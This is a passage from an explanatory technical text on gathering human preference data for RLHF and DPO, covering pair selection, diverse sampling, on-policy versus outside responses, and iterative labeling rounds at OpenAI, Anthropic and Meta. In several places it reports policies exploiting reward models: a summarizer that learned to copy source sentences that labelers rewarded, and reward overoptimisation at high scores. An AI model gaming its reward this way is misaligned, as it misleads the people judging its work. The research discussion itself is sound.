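where u(a, b) is the similarity of the two responses, s(a) is the average similarity of a to the other samples, and λ is a weight. The s terms serve as a guess at quality, since a response that resembles most of the others is less likely to be a fluke. The last term penalizes a pair for being alike. The method sends the pair with the highest score to the labeler.

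With 128 responses sampled per prompt, the trained model beat the starting model 60.3% of the time when pairs were chosen with λ = 1, compared with 57.1% when they were chosen at random. The gap was smaller under a second reward model used as a check, at 57.0% against 55.5%. Labeling all 128 responses to every prompt raised the win rate from 60.3% to 67.3% but required 64 times as many labels.

Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty for similarity, so the method picks the two most typical responses. This lowered the win rate to 55.3%, below the result for random pairs, apparently because good responses make poor comparisons when they are too much alike. A team that picks the "best" two samples for its labelers could therefore get worse results than one that picks two at random.

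### When ordinary sampling leaves out a point of view

Choosing from a large sample works only if the sample contains what the team needs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always gives a secular reply, the sample may contain no religious one for labelers to choose, and the dataset then can't show that anyone would have preferred it.

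To find out how common this is, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, people chose among an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B and three that the researchers had prepared, one balanced and two that leaned toward opposite values. The main analysis covered two contrasts from research on world values:

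- Traditional values emphasize religion and custom, while secular-rational values emphasize reason and social change.
- Survival values emphasize economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasize individual autonomy.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

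Sampling more than once didn't widen the range of values much. Averaged across models, a set of four responses included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. The team also tried temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, but a model can express the same outlook in many ways.

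Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to get responses that reflect traditional values. If each response independently has a 4% chance of reflecting them, a set of four will include at least one such response about 15% of the time. Raising that to 60% would take 23 responses. The chance varies by prompt, so some prompts would need more than 23.

To solve this, the team had one model write all four responses together. They instructed it to write "four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker between them. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular first response makes a second secular one less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. The instruction names no particular values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival response from 30%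 to 53%.

The researchers tested whether models could learn from the more varied responses. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of responses: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that the Llama model wrote together under a different instruction. GPT-4o labeled the pairs according to one chosen value, such as tradition, and later judged whether the fine-tuned model expressed that value more than the original model did. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets did little better than chance, while those fine-tuned on the responses written together won about 70 to 90% of the time.

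GPT-4o provided both the labels and the verdicts, and it agreed with hand labels on only 86% of the comparisons for one contrast and 78% for the other. That matters less than it might because GPT-4o judged all three sets of responses. A more important limitation is that the experiment measured only whether a model could learn a value, not whether the responses were more accurate or useful. A team that wanted contrast in length or caution could presumably ask for that instead, but it would have to check the results itself.

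Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. It has 233,319 comparisons, 66% in languages other than English. A "comparison" here appears to mean one choice among four responses, since the median labeler made 67 of them in 26 conversations of two to four turns each. If so, the dataset would yield about 700,000 pairs. Labelers earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

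More varied responses also produce more disagreement among labelers, and an ordinary reward model can't represent it. If half of the labelers prefer the religious reply to the grieving person and half prefer the secular one, the model fits their labels best by giving both the same reward. The dataset would then cost more to collect without changing what the policy learns about this prompt. A team benefits from the disagreement only if it keeps track of who chose what, for example to train a model that adapts to its user. Community Alignment allows for this. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can also measure how often people are really divided.

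In the first turn of every conversation, labelers saw three responses written together in a single output and one ordinary Llama response written separately. Including the ordinary response makes sense because it is closest to what users would get. But it may be longer or more polished because it didn't have to share an output with other responses. A team that copies this design should check how often the ordinary response wins, and whether it still wins when all four are about the same length.

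## Deciding whose responses to compare: the model in training or other models

A team that samples responses from its own model has to pay for new labels on all of them. Public datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of labeled comparisons between other models' responses, and a stronger model may write better answers than the team's own. Whether a team should use these responses depends on whether it plans to train a reward model or to train the policy directly with DPO, though researchers often don't distinguish between the two cases.

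In the classic method, the comparisons train only the reward model, while DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled responses (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024). A comparison between two other models' responses may therefore be useful for training a reward model, which only has to learn which response is better, but much less useful for training a DPO policy, which has to learn to produce responses like the better one.

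### Four meanings of "on-policy"

Researchers also use the word "on-policy" in different ways, so a result about on-policy data may not concern the current policy's responses at all:

- *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, calls a dataset "strictly on-policy" if one response in each pair comes from the policy. The other comes from a different model.
- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, apply the term to reward models. They call a reward model on-policy if it started from the same line of models as the policy, whoever wrote the responses in its training data.
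- *P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, counts any response to which the reference model gives more than a tiny probability.
- *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a model's own responses off-policy if the model wrote them before training began.

By this last definition, almost all human-labeled comparisons are off-policy. Lambert describes a typical contract in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and a policy can change several times in that period. People who collect preferences therefore usually settle for responses from the current family of models.

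### Why a reward model needs the policy's responses

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies how a reward model fitted to the fine-tuned model's responses becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses.

If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, more labels on the old responses won't solve this. Suppose labelers prefer more bullet points up to six per answer and fewer beyond that, but the reward model can learn only a linear relationship between bullet count and reward. The fine-tuned model's answers contain zero to four bullets, so "more bullets are better" predicts every label correctly. After training, the policy's answers contain 15 to 20, and the same rule gets every pair wrong. A few dozen labels on the new answers would reveal the error,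 but another million on the old ones would not. Real reward models are much more flexible, but the argument holds as long as they are imperfect.

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for the change without buying labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give each one the weight

weight = (π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x)) × (π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses. If the policy is now three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 1.5 times. Retraining after every policy update would take too much computing, so they do it at intervals. They report better policies than standard PPO or DPO produced on a summarization task and a chatbot task. The correction adds no responses or labels, so this is good evidence that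 the mismatch itself does harm.

However, weights can't supply missing comparisons. No labeled answer in the bullet example has more than four bullets, so no weighting can show that 15 is too many. The weights can also become extreme. If the policy is just 2% more likely to write each token of a 300-token response, it is about 380 times as likely to write the whole response, and a few such comparisons can dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

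*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels. It adapts the reward model during PPO using unlabeled responses from the latest policy, and reports that the policy then improved faster. Labeling the latest responses is more expensive, but it is the only one of these remedies that trains the reward model on human judgments of those responses, which is the main reason to collect comparisons repeatedly.

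### The reward model's starting weights

Lambert writes that research has shown on-policy data to be particularly important for RLHF, compared with public datasets that pool responses from popular models. He cites *RewardBench 2*, which he co-wrote, but that study's main result concerns which model the reward model was initialized from, rather than whose responses it was trained on.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. They averaged the policy's scores over nine tests. It scored 54.1 before training. They also measured how accurately each reward model picked out correct answers on their benchmark, and how well it chose the best of 16 finished responses from the same policy. Leaving aside three reward models that they deliberately trained on reversed labels, the results were as follows:

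| Reward model started from | Comparisons used | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (9 models) | Tülu's, some with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tülu's, some with Skywork's added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

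The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at choosing among finished responses but the worst at training the policy. The comparisons can't explain this, because one Llama-based reward model had the same data, learning rate and number of passes as two Tülu-based ones, yet its policy scored only 56.4, while theirs scored 59.5 and 60.3. This gap appeared even though Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

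One possible reason is that reward models slightly favor responses from their own model family, as Malik and colleagues found when they had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy toward writing like Llama instead of toward better answers. It would have less opportunity to do so when it only picks from 16 responses the policy has already written. The study didn't test this explanation, and it covers only one policy and three mismatched reward models.

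The two reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons come closer to testing the effect of the data. They started from Tülu, but their policies scored 1 to 4 points lower than those of the reward models also trained on Tülu's comparisons. Some of Tülu's comparisons include the policy's own responses, but they also use the same mix of prompts as the PPO training, and Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts. To isolate the effect of the responses, a team would have to train two reward models from the same weights on the same prompts, one with the policy's responses and one with another model's, and run PPO with each, which none of these studies did.

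### What other models' responses add to a reward model

Adding Skywork's comparisons to Tülu's did no visible harm to the reward models that started from Tülu, whose policies scored 59.8 to 60.4. For the reward models that started from Llama Instruct, the policies scored 54.5 and 55.8 with the added comparisons and 56.4 without them, but three runs are too few to show that the added data caused the difference. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta also mixed outside comparisons with their own. They first trained their reward models on open preference datasets while they were still collecting their own comparisons. After they had their own, they saw no sign that the open data made the reward models worse. They kept it in the mixture, hoping it would help the reward models generalize and make them harder for the policy to exploit.

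That is weak evidence of a benefit, since the team reported only that it found no harm. Meta also had more than a million comparisons between its own models' responses, so its experience doesn't show that open datasets are enough on their own. But open comparisons are already labeled, at no cost to the team using them, and the labels stay valid as the policy changes. If one of two answers about tax was better last year, it is still better this year unless the law has changed, even if the policy no longer writes like either.

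Responses from other models can also reveal a fault that all of the policy's responses share, such as a missing medical warning. Adding a single response that includes the warning, from another model or a pharmacist, can let labelers compare answers with and without it.

### The case for the policy's own responses in DPO

In 2024, several studies found that policies learn best from their own responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) compared many training methods. Those that sampled from the policy during training or actively made some responses less likely did better than those that did neither, such as imitating the good responses in a fixed dataset. The paper's explanation is that the better methods concentrate the policy's probability on some of the best responses instead of spreading it over everything that resembles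 a good example. DPO makes rejected responses less likely, so it has one of these advantages even with a fixed dataset.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, examines why sampling during training beats a fixed dataset. Neither the range of responses in the fixed dataset nor their quality could explain the gap on its own. Policies trained on fixed data became good at picking the better of two responses but were worse at writing good ones, while policies trained on fresh samples showed the opposite pattern. A team that judges a DPO run by how often the policy ranks pairs correctly could therefore badly misjudge how well it writes responses.

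Both studies are about sampling throughout training. Two others from the same year are more relevant to a team that labels one dataset and trains on it. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses to math problems, and DPO worked best when both responses came from the policy. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's reference solutions, so even these were less useful than the policy's own attempts.

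*Tulu 3* compares three preference datasets built from the same prompts: one with responses only from other models, one in which every pair included a response from the model in training, and a mixture of the two. GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The paper reports that including responses from the model in training improved the average result over using only other models' responses. Every pair still had at least one response from another model, so this supports including some responses from the model in training, but not using them exclusively. For the prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning, the final mix had 19,444 comparisons with a response from the model in training and 96,911 without one.

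*P²-DPO* offers a mathematical reason why outside responses might teach a policy little. DPO gives each comparison the weight

σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), where r(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model π₀, so at the start every reward is 0 and every comparison has a weight of ½. This is true even if π₀ would almost never write the preferred response. According to the paper, the reward in that case becomes enormous and the weight vanishes, because the fraction has a denominator close to zero. But at the start the numerator is just as small.

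A more modest version of the argument does work. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes each of the 300 tokens in the preferred response 10% more likely, while the probability of the rejected response stays the same. The preferred response's reward rises to 0.1 × 300 × log 1.1, or 2.9, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. What the policy has learned depends on how likely the tokens were to begin with:

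| Source of the preferred response | Probability of each token before | Probability after | Chance of writing the whole response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.90 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Another model | 0.30 | 0.33 | Practically zero |

In both cases DPO has nearly stopped learning from the comparison, but the policy can write the better response only in the first case. In the second, it has only learned to rank the pair correctly, much like the policies in the DeepMind study. These numbers are invented. Outside responses still have some use, because a policy can pick up general habits from a response it would never write word for word.

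### When other models' responses work better

Results from 2025 limit the advice to use on-policy data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either responses from UltraFeedback, which come from a varied pool of other models, or responses from the model in training. The prompts came from the same dataset, and one model judge labeled everything. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

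| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned extensively, learned more from its own responses every time. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own in the first round. Its own responses became much more useful after that. Phi-2 barely changed, but it never did better with its own responses. Two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with other models' responses each time, although Pythia's win rate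 stayed below 3%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied responses, because it rarely writes anything good enough to learn from, and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama 3's responses and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama 3's responses, 3.0 from more of UltraFeedback's, and 12.5 from its own.

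In the InCo-DPO study, Wang and colleagues found that a single stronger model could be enough. A lightly tuned version of Mistral 7B did significantly better when trained on responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, than on its own. Zephyr is also a lightly tuned Mistral 7B, so both studies found that such a model benefits from other models' responses. Qwen's larger lead in quality may have made up for the lack of variety. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which their developers had tuned more thoroughly, did worse with Qwen's responses than with their own.

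Wang and colleagues then combined the two sources by having the stronger model write the first few tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. They measured how natural each response was for the policy on a scale from 0 to about 1, where the policy's own responses usually score above 0.9 and other models' below 0.6. Borrowing fewer than ten tokens raised the responses' rewards and barely lowered their naturalness scores. Models trained on these responses outperformed those trained on either source alone.

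The quality of the preferred response seems to matter more than which model wrote it. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on different pairs. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

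They also tested whether on-policy responses could make up for poor data:

| Preferred responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of on-policy data helped much more when the preferred responses were already good, and doubling the share added nothing. With high-quality responses, however, the on-policy data also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 58.6 to about 56.5. A team that follows only a chat benchmark would miss this drop.

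*Tulu 3* contains another sign that outside responses help only while they are better than the policy's. The team's own mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for its 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for its 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspects that UltraFeedback did relatively badly with the larger model because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models.

### Choosing a source

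If a reward model will guide PPO, the labeling budget is best spent on the current policy's responses. These matter most when training will be long or the penalty for drift is weak, because the policy will move furthest from any older data. Publicly available comparisons are worth adding if they don't lower the reward model's accuracy on a held-out set of the policy's responses. Collecting new labels on other models' responses makes sense mainly for prompts where all of the policy's samples share a fault. The reward model should start from the policy's weights or those of a closely related model. This precaution seems unnecessary if a team will only use the reward model to pick the best of several finished responses.

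For DPO, the choice depends on whether the outside responses are better than the policy's. To test this, Sun and colleagues propose sampling two responses from each source for every prompt and having a judge compare each policy response with each outside one. If the outside responses win more than half of the comparisons, they propose training on those first. The policy's responses won 62% of the time for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula defines these as the outside responses' shares, but its conclusions make sense only if they are the policy's.) After one round of training on outside responses, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, which correctly indicated that it should switch to training on its own responses.

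The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases with DPO. The exception was Zephyr after one round of training on its own responses, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still learned more from outside responses. A model judged the comparisons in these experiments, but a team could instead have labelers compare one pair of responses for each of 200 prompts. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so a result of 62% would be clear but 53% would not. If the result is unclear, the team could combine responses from both sources, as Tülu 3 did.

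Other developers' terms may also forbid using their models' responses. A developer that already has the strongest model can't get better responses from another model, so it would need people to write them or to correct its own model's responses.

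## Collecting in repeated rounds as the model changes

Labels on a policy's responses become less useful as training changes what the policy writes. Developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds, and one round usually has six steps:

1. The team connects one or more of its current models to the labeling interface.
2. Labelers compare the models' responses until they have completed a batch.
3. The team sets part of the batch aside as a test set.
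4. It retrains the reward model on the rest of the batch and, usually, on all earlier batches.
5. It uses the new reward model to retrain the policy.
6. It checks that the new policy is better than the old one and connects it to the labeling interface for the next batch.

The test set should contain whole conversations. Successive turns share most of their text, so training a reward model on the third turn of a conversation also exposes it to much of the fourth.

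The loop can also be written as an algorithm. With D₁ to Dₜ for the batches so far and π₀ for the fine-tuned model from which the policy started, round t is:

- rₜ = the reward model that best fits D₁, …, Dₜ
- πₜ = the policy that maximizes the average of rₜ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))
- Dₜ₊₁ = labeled comparisons between responses from πₜ

Teams differ in which model they start from when they train a new policy. Bai and colleagues trained a new model in every round, and Touvron and colleagues went back to the base model for each new version of Llama 2-Chat. In iterative DPO, as *PILAF* (2025) describes it, the team samples responses from the current model, has them labeled, and trains that same model further.

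Continuing from the current model can weaken the penalty for drift if the team also makes that model the new reference. The policy that maximizes the first round's objective is proportional to π₀ exp(r₁/β). If it replaces π₀ as the reference in the second round, the best policy becomes proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y)) / β)

After five rounds with similar reward models, the summed reward is about five times as large as a single reward, so the policy can drift as far from π₀ as it could in one round with β divided by five. A team that wants the same limit on drift from π₀ in every round should keep π₀ as the reference.

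Researchers can study repeated rounds cheaply by simulating the labelers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a much larger "gold" reward model supplies the labels, so the researchers can score each new policy with the same model that produced the labels. But this simulation leaves out labeler fatigue and misread instructions, which are common reasons for a real round to go wrong.

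### From continuous collection to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers picked the best of four summaries. In the "offline" version, they judged only the original model's summaries. In the "online" version, they judged the current policy's summaries while reinforcement learning was running.

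The online system needed a schedule so that the policy didn't get too far ahead of the labelers. Before the policy could write its nth training summary, out of two million, the labelers had to have completed

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total. This puts most of the labeling early. Half of the labels after the first N₀ had to arrive in the first 29% of training, and three-quarters by the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels so far.

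With 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) In two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and online collection made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks needed so little data.

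The summarization results favor fresh labels, but each comes from a single pair of training runs. Runs can vary enough that, on Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Online collection was also hard to manage. A bug in data collection, reward modeling or reinforcement learning stopped all three. By the time the labeling company identified a poor labeler, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's labels.

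The online policy had mostly learned to copy, a serious problem that went unnoticed until training was over. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler can check a copied sentence very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed the problem partly because online collection made quality control harder.

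"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommends batches as a compromise between online and offline collection. The team collects labels, trains the reward model, trains the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then collects labels on the new policy. Labels can take much longer to arrive than in online collection, which leaves time to check them, and the team can fix one component without stopping the others.

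*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected labels for its Reddit summaries in batches. The rounds differed because the team kept changing its collection and training procedures as labels accumulated. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes many rounds in which labelers compared outputs from the best policy available at the time.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

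Bai and colleagues began collecting data in rounds because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. To measure this, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored its responses with the other. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was probably not real.

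They attributed this to the dataset having too few very good responses. A policy trained to get high scores should produce more such responses, and labeling them should make the next reward model more accurate at the quality level the policy has now reached.

They collected three datasets with successively better models:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
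|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 samples from the initial model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The initial model was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A reward model trained on the base data chose the best of every 16 samples. The last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on all three datasets. Its accuracy fell as the responses improved, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

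Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so labelers could see little difference between the responses they compare. The team therefore deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in the same training run. Labelers' choices between the policies' responses also showed which policies were better.

Labelers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained only on the first two datasets. But the online policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team compared two policies trained with the same settings and total amount of data, one using the 44,000 base comparisons and the other using about 15,000 from each dataset. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

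This is good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons between the initial model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, because two-thirds of the mixture came from the base and rejection-sampling datasets, and the rejection-sampling data alone might explain the improvement. A third policy, trained on 22,000 comparisons from each of those two datasets, would have tested whether it does.

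Bai and colleagues add that their group of labelers changed during the project and probably improved. Better labelers may therefore have judged the later data, and equalizing the amount of data doesn't remove that difference. The prompts also differed, because each policy trained on prompts from its own comparisons and on some that a model had generated.

Even with weekly updates, the reward models' predictions did not match labelers' preferences among the online policies. The team attributes a significant part of the mismatch to responses that differed from those in the reward model's training data.

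### Llama 2's 14 batches

Meta used rounds on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues collected labels on the latest models before each new round of training, and their labelers delivered 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per response | Tokens per example, including earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 | 547 |
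| 2 | 17,072 | 4.0 | 171 | 555 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 196 | 603 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 183 | 653 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 | 604 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 198 | 655 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 210 | 662 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 212 | 670 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 215 | 675 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 | 724 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 251 | 812 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 251 | 817 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 4.2 | 256 | 906 |
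| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 | 1,008 |
| Total | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234 | 799 |

The first seven batches contain 20% of the comparisons, while the last three contain 45%. The batches grew because Meta brought in more labelers and because experienced labelers worked faster. Most of the comparisons are therefore between responses from the later, better models.

The responses also became 63% longer between the first batch and the last. The team says it deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations, but the average number of turns was about the same at the end as at the start. Most of the growth in example length therefore came from longer responses, and annotators had more to read for each comparison.

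Meta trained five main versions of the policy during this period, about one for every three batches. Up to the fourth version, it trained them only by rejection sampling. The third version learned only from responses the second had written, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems.

The new version started again from the base model, so the problem must have come from the data. If the second version rarely wrote good rhymes, its best responses would have contained few for the third to learn from. From then on, the team also included the best responses from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though it gives no figures. In *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert interprets the problem as a common form of overfitting to the reward model.

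Llama 2-Chat improved over the rounds. It overtook ChatGPT in helpfulness and safety after the third version, as judged by Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. But the later versions also benefited from far more data, and the last one from PPO. Meta didn't train a model on the same number of comparisons collected all at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from working in rounds.

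### What a late batch is worth

As the models improved, labelers found it harder to choose between their responses. The share of comparisons rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically from batch to batch, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta's final reward models were also much less accurate on these near ties:

| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
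|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Each reward model was tested on its own kind of comparison. On near ties, both were only slightly better than chance. The labels are probably part of the reason, since labelers also agreed with one another less often when the responses were similar.

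The changing mix of ratings makes it hard to compare accuracy between batches. Meta didn't publish the exact shares, but some invented ones illustrate the problem:

| | Early batch | Late batch |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 15% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the helpfulness reward model | 67.9% | 61.7% |

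The reward model has the same accuracy on each kind of comparison in both batches, yet its overall accuracy falls by six points. A team that saw only the overall figures might think its model had become worse. Comparing accuracy within each rating would avoid this mistake.

Meta's overall figures may be slightly too high for the same reason. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the easier early batches are overrepresented in the test set. The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons but supply only 21% of the test examples. Holding out a fixed number also kept 18% of the first batch out of training, compared with 0.4% of the last.

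Near ties reduce the value of a late batch. If the early batch in the example had 50,000 comparisons and the late one 250,000, the late batch would have five times as many labels but only 2.5 times as many pairs with a clear winner (75,000 versus 30,000). In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Meta paid about $8 million for its preference data, or $5.64 per comparison. At that price, the last three batches would have cost about $3.6 million.

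However, a pair with a clear winner may be more useful when it comes from a late round than from an early one, because it shows a mistake that the current policy still makes. Labels on an older model's responses might never reveal that mistake. Touvron and colleagues also found that their reward models were still improving as they added data, so they expected more labels to help.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons why a reward model is less accurate on good responses, and each has a different remedy. If the dataset has too few good responses, more labels should help. If telling good responses apart takes more knowledge than the reward model has, the team needs a larger reward model. If the two responses are equally good, neither more labels nor a larger model will help much, and the team needs harder prompts or more varied responses.

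### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. In each, Meta collected new comparisons, trained a reward model, fine-tuned the language model on responses the reward model selected, and then trained it further with DPO.

After each round, Meta deployed several models to its labelers and took the two responses to each prompt from different models. Meta had trained these models on different mixtures of data, and some had particular strengths. For code, it built a specialist model by continuing to train the base model on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, and used it to collect labels on programming tasks. As the models improved, labelers wrote more complex prompts in areas where the models were still weak.

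Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because old labels stay useful for longer in reward model training than in DPO.

For both methods, Meta kept only the pairs in which labelers had rated one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other. This filter would remove 70% of the late batch in the example above. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report what share of pairs the filter removed or how the models would have performed without it.

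Labelers could also improve the response they had chosen, by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first. Editing is especially useful in late rounds, when both candidates may be good but share a weakness. If two summaries of a lease both leave out the notice period, a labeler can create a clear difference by adding it to the chosen one. However, editing takes more work than choosing and moves the response further from what the policy would write.

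Meta also made the labeling task harder. To teach the model to use tools such as a search engine, Meta first trained it on generated examples so that labelers would have less to correct. Labelers started with single requests, then moved on to longer conversations and finally to tasks that took several steps. They could compare the model's messages one at a time, so a single comparison could show whether the model had searched badly or misread good results.

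Another round helps only if it adds new information. In early experiments with code, Meta found that training its largest model on examples the model had generated itself did not help and could even make it worse. Training was more successful after Meta ran the generated programs and kept only those that passed its tests. These examples were for supervised fine-tuning, but the same limit probably applies to preference rounds, because a reward model that labels new responses without new human judgments or tests can only repeat what it has already learned.

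*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a partial exception for diffusion models, which are typically used to generate images. In each round, the project used the latest generator to produce new data and updated the reward model without human labels for each pair. The reward model improved every round, but the gains became very small after several rounds.

### Keeping the guidelines constant

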